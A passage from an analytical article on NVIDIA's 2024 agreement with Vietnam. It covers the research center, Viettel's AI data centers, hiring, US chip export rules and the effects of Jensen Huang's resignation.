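VINASA, a Vietnamese software trade association, formed an AI ethics committee around the same time, though it had no apparent connection with the NVIDIA agreement. VOVWORLD covered both in one article. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI researcher, praised the committee as a step toward transparency and accountability. According to Salian, Bengio and Huang were both in Hanoi that week to receive the VinFuture Prize for their contributions to deep learning.

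On 23 September 2025, Dung, by then a deputy prime minister under Chinh, met three NVIDIA executives, including Marc Hamilton, vice president of solutions architecture and engineering. Dung asked the company to help improve Vietnam's legal framework for AI, starting with the AI law that the government planned to submit to the National Assembly later that year. He also asked for more scholarships and closer work with startups. Thuy Dung placed the meeting in Hanoi, but Hai Yen placed it in Ho Chi Minh City. Ho Chi Minh City is more likely, because NVIDIA was holding an event there that day, at which the NIC's deputy director spoke, according to NVIDIA's *Vietnam Puts AI at the Center of Its Economic Strategy*.

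The request for help came late. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law* reports that the government told the Ministry of Science and Technology in late August to draft the law, and that the ministry rushed it out. Public consultation ran from 29 September, six days after the meeting, to 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Draft Law*. NVIDIA would have had little time to influence the first draft, though it could have commented during the consultation or advised officials privately afterward.

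Neither Thuy Dung nor Hai Yen reported how the executives answered, so it is unknown whether NVIDIA did. Governments often consult technology companies on such laws, and NVIDIA knows far more about AI than most ministries do. But it also stood to gain from parts of the law. The draft's safety, transparency and human oversight requirements for high-risk AI systems would mostly affect the companies that supply those systems, rather than a seller of chips. The final law's commitment to national computing capacity could bring NVIDIA a lot of business. Officials may well have included that commitment without prompting, because Chinh had been asking for large data centers and high-performance computing since 2023.

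## What has come of the agreement?

By the summer of 2026, NVIDIA had engineers in Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City and was recruiting for the VRDC in both. The company does not appear to have announced when the center opened or how many people work there, so its start date is known only roughly. In September 2025, more than nine months after the signing, Hai Yen still used the future tense for both the VRDC and the data center. In June 2026, Steven Truong, an NVIDIA vice president, said the research center had grown by about 90% between 2025 and 2026, according to Vietstock's *Enterprises signal confidence in Hà Nội's long-term growth strategy* (2026), so it probably had some staff in 2025.

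Vietstock calls the centre the "Vietnam Innovation and Development Centre", or VIDC. Two weeks after Truong's speech, NVIDIA advertised a job at its "Vietnam R&D Center (VRDC)", so both names most likely refer to the same place.

In the same speech, Truong said NVIDIA Vietnam, the company's whole local business, had grown by about 130%. It is unclear what either percentage measures. For the research center, which sells nothing, it is probably staff, while for NVIDIA Vietnam it could be staff, spending or revenue. Neither figure means much without a starting point, since growth of 90% could take a center from 20 engineers to 38, or from 500 to 950. Truong was also speaking at an investment promotion event, where Hanoi was presenting its master plan and executives were praising the city.

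A job advertisement, *Director, Engineering* (2026), gives better evidence about the center's work. In July 2026, NVIDIA was looking for a director to build and lead engineering teams in Vietnam. The teams would write the system software underneath NVIDIA's AI products and develop its NIMs, which are AI models packaged so that customers can run them on their own servers. They would also test how large computer systems cope with heavy loads and breakdowns. NVIDIA asked for at least 15 years' experience in software engineering, including six in senior leadership, which suggests that the center is more than a showroom.

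This is the software development that NVIDIA promised in December 2024. There is less evidence that it has worked with startups, universities and government agencies, as it also promised. Truong said NVIDIA's engineers in Vietnam were helping leading local companies build large language models with NeMo, its software for developing them, but he didn't name the companies or the models.

### Capital and hiring

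In August 2025, NVIDIA's Vietnamese subsidiary raised its charter capital from 2.4 billion dong (about $91,000) to 28.2 billion dong ($1.1 million), Hai Yen reported in *Nvidia raises Vietnam entity's capital 11-fold as part of local expansion* (2025). Charter capital is the money that a Vietnamese company's owners commit to it, as recorded in its registration. A subsidiary can spend much more than this if its parent lends it money or pays it for its engineers' work. The parent can also invest in the country through other companies. For example, an American subsidiary of NVIDIA held VinBrain, so this figure would not include the purchase of VinBrain.

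The increase suggests that NVIDIA expected its local company to do more. But $1.1 million might pay a few dozen experienced engineers for a year, and it would buy only a few servers of the kind Viettel has been installing.

NVIDIA Vietnam registered to provide software and systems services, but by May 2026 its parent was also recruiting for factory work. The dozens of open positions included manufacturing test engineers, factory planners and inventory specialists, and several required fluent Chinese (Hai Yen, *Nvidia expands Vietnam hiring*, 2026). One test engineer would spend most of the time in the factories of Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, helping to build SXM modules. These are small GPU boards that plug directly into a server, and NVIDIA uses the format for its most powerful data center products.

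These jobs are separate from the VRDC's. They are closer to what Chinh asked for in 2023 than anything announced at the signing, although the workers would assemble and test boards carrying finished GPUs rather than make the chips. The advertisement doesn't prove production has begun. Hai Yen treats it as a sign that NVIDIA "may be preparing" to assemble such hardware in Vietnam, which seems about right. If the 130% counts staff, this kind of hiring could explain why NVIDIA Vietnam grew faster than its research center.

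Hai Yen's article on charter capital also reported that NVIDIA had pledged to move parts of its supply chain to Vietnam, with a much larger investment of $4–4.5 billion over four years and about 4,000 direct jobs. The article on hiring traces the pledge to Dung's former ministry, which said in late 2024 that NVIDIA had signed agreements with partners to relocate some manufacturing. Under such agreements, much of the money could come from the partners, since a company like Foxconn would normally pay for its own factories. The sum therefore can't be added to NVIDIA's own investment in Vietnam without knowing who is spending it.

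### The Viettel data center

Viettel now has an AI data center with NVIDIA GPUs, but it is unclear whether Viettel built any of it under the agreement. The center, Hoa Lac 2, is in a high-tech park outside Hanoi. It has 2,400 server racks, more than 100 "server clusters" with NVIDIA's H200 GPUs, and one DGX B200, a newer NVIDIA machine, according to VNA's *Hoa Lac 2 becomes first Asia Pacific AI data centre*.

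The building is probably older than the agreement. In April 2024, eight months before the signing, Viettel opened a 30-megawatt data center in the same park, also with more than 2,400 racks, as Minh Anh reported in *Military-run telco Viettel inaugurates biggest data center in Vietnam* (2024). It was Viettel's fourteenth, and VNA still counted 14 in June 2026, so Viettel had probably not opened another, unless it had closed an old one or changed how it counts.

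In February 2026, Viettel announced that it had launched Vietnam's first DGX B200. The machine is a single server with eight GPUs, though VOV's *Viettel launches Vietnam's first Nvidia DGX B200 supercomputer for AI development* calls it a supercomputer. Viettel planned to use the server to train Vietnamese language models and offered to share computing capacity with universities, research institutes and companies.

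The H200s matter more, but their number is harder to work out. A "cluster" normally means several servers working together, but the word may be a loose translation for a single server. If each one is a server with eight GPUs, Viettel has somewhat more than 800 H200s, close to the 1,000 GPUs its head had proposed to Huang for 2025. Such servers draw about 10 kilowatts each, so a hundred of them would need about one megawatt of the building's 30. Most of Hoa Lac 2 would then be used for ordinary storage and cloud computing. If each cluster is instead several servers, Viettel could have several thousand GPUs, a large share of Vietnam's total.

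In June 2026, Viettel announced that the Uptime Institute, an American company that rates data centers, had certified Hoa Lac 2 at its Tier III standard. The standard means staff can take any part of the power or cooling system out of service for maintenance without shutting down the computers. Viettel ran the tests on working H200 servers, although most operators use simulated loads. The servers gave off three to four times the normal heat, and the cooling held the temperature at around 27°C. The certificate is good evidence that the building can support AI servers, but it doesn't show how many are installed there or who uses them.

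Viettel is also building a data center at An Khanh, in Hanoi, and planned to open the first phase in the second quarter of 2026. The project will cost 17.5 trillion dong ($667 million) and is designed for 60 megawatts, twice the capacity of the center that opened in 2024, according to Hanoi Times. Viettel is building another outside Ho Chi Minh City. It wants 24 data centers by 2030 with a combined capacity of 560 megawatts, according to Viettel America's *Viettel Kicks Off Construction of Southeast Asia's Top-10 Data Center*.

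Any of these could be the AI data center in the agreement. If the two sides meant to expand a center that Viettel already had, as The Diplomat reported at the time, the H200s at Hoa Lac may be the result. If they meant a new building, An Khanh is a better candidate. But neither VNA nor VOV mentions the agreement in its article on Hoa Lac. Both link Viettel's investment to Resolution 57, a Communist Party policy on science and technology. Viettel had planned to buy GPUs before December 2024 and might have bought the same ones without the agreement.

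### NVIDIA's proposals of August 2026

On 20 August 2026, Vikram Rao, the NVIDIA vice president in charge of Southeast Asia, made four proposals to Vu Hai Quan, the minister of science and technology. He offered help with Vietnamese-owned language models and with AI infrastructure and GPU capacity. He also proposed expanding training and support for startups, partly by including courses from NVIDIA's Deep Learning Institute in university degrees, and helping Vietnamese AI companies sell their products in Southeast Asia and later worldwide.

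Rao compared Vietnam with South Korea, which plans to have 200,000 to 250,000 GPUs within five years, according to the Ministry of Science and Technology. That would be at least 13 times as many as NVIDIA thinks Vietnam has now.

Quan told his officials to work with NVIDIA on a joint action plan with defined tasks, resources and timetables. So 20 months after the signing, the two sides had not yet written down who would do what and when, at least for these proposals. The 2024 talks had already covered infrastructure, training and startups. In its account, the ministry does not mention the December agreement or the VRDC, although it names Viettel and FPT among NVIDIA's partners.

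This does not show that the earlier plans had failed. NVIDIA sells GPUs and will presumably keep proposing that Vietnam buy more, however many it has. Since the signing, Chinh had also left office and Dung's ministry had merged into the finance ministry, so a new minister may have wanted his own plan. Still, if the government and NVIDIA had already had a detailed timetable for computing capacity, Rao would more likely have reported on its progress.

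### Can Vietnam get the chips?

Any such plan depends on the US government, which can require companies to get a license before exporting advanced chips. In November 2026, the US introduced this requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. NVIDIA then asked the manufacturers of its servers to stop shipping them to the four Southeast Asian countries, according to VietNamNet's *Nvidia bất ngờ khóa nguồn cung chip AI đến 4 quốc gia* (2026) ("Nvidia unexpectedly cuts off AI chip supply to four countries").

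Vietnam is not on the November 2026 list, but that does not make it exempt. In October 2023, between Chinh's visit to NVIDIA and Huang's to Hanoi, the US Commerce Department extended its license requirement for powerful data center GPUs, such as the H100, to a group of countries that included Vietnam. It intended to approve most applications for Vietnam, unless the buyer had its headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The countries on the 2026 list were not in that group. Unless Washington has since removed Vietnam from the group, as Vietnamese leaders had asked, the new rule may only bring its neighbors closer to the restrictions Vietnam already faces.

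Vietnam nearly faced a stricter limit in 2025. That January, the Biden administration published a rule that would have limited most countries, including Vietnam, to roughly 50,000 advanced GPUs each through 2027. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. Vietnam would not have reached the limit yet, since NVIDIA put the country's total at no more than 15,000 in August 2026, but the limit would have ruled out plans on the scale of South Korea's.

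NVIDIA's chips have reached Vietnam despite the license requirement. FPT has H100s and H200s, and Viettel has H200s and the newer B200. But approvals could slow or stop. Viettel may be at greater risk than FPT because it belongs to the military, and American officials could decide to scrutinize military buyers more closely.

The halt in shipments to Vietnam's neighbors might lead companies that had planned data centers in Malaysia or Thailand to consider Vietnam instead. But if many orders moved there, Washington would have an obvious reason to tighten the rules for Vietnam too.

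### Huang's resignation

Huang resigned as president, chief executive and board member on 12 November 2026, effective immediately. NVIDIA said the board had made Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, interim chief executive and begun looking inside and outside the company for a permanent one. Harvey Jones, the new chair, said he expected "operations, customer commitments and product roadmap" to continue without interruption. Companies usually offer such reassurance when a chief executive leaves suddenly. Jones's assurance would cover GPUs that Viettel has ordered, but not necessarily the growth of a research center.

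Four days later, Marc Knapper, the US ambassador to Vietnam when the agreement was signed, argued in VnExpress' *Ván cược AI Việt Nam 'hậu Jensen Huang'* (2026) ("Vietnam's AI bet after Jensen Huang") that Vietnam had never staked its AI ambitions on one man but had lost its patron at the top of NVIDIA. Dozens of executives reported directly to Huang, and the biggest decisions, including where to put research centers, depended on his judgment. Knapper thinks projects such as the AI data center could slow down until NVIDIA has a permanent chief executive, because interim leaders tend to protect the main business and review commitments that are not yet final. He also expects Washington to look more closely at the flow of advanced chips into Asia.

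Knapper is probably right that Huang's interest helped Vietnam, and a new chief executive will not have made the "second home" promise. But the data center is a poor example of the risk. If it belongs to Viettel, as Dung said at the signing, Viettel decides how fast to build it, and Kress has good reason to keep selling the GPUs. The VRDC is more vulnerable because NVIDIA pays for it and can stop hiring at any time. Even there, Knapper's own evidence is fairly reassuring. He repeats the 90% growth figure and notes that the center's engineers contribute to NVIDIA's main global programs. If NVIDIA wanted to save money, those engineers would be harder to cut than a center that existed mostly to please a host government.

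The relationship had also come to depend less on Huang before he left. Hamilton, Truong and Rao handled the public dealings with Vietnam in 2025 and 2026. All three worked under Huang, though, and may have had backing from him that outsiders couldn't see.

Knapper advises Vietnam to make its case again on business grounds and turn the goodwill of Huang's years into milestones that don't depend on any individual. He now runs a consultancy, Knapper Global Advisory, which could gain clients if companies or officials worry about the change at NVIDIA. His advice is still sound, and Quan had asked for much the same thing in August, before Huang's departure was an issue. The milestones might include a set number of engineers at the VRDC by a certain date, or a set amount of computing time for Vietnamese startups. NVIDIA has little reason to accept such terms as a favor, but it wants Vietnam to adopt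 a national plan for buying more GPUs, and the government could ask for the milestones in return.
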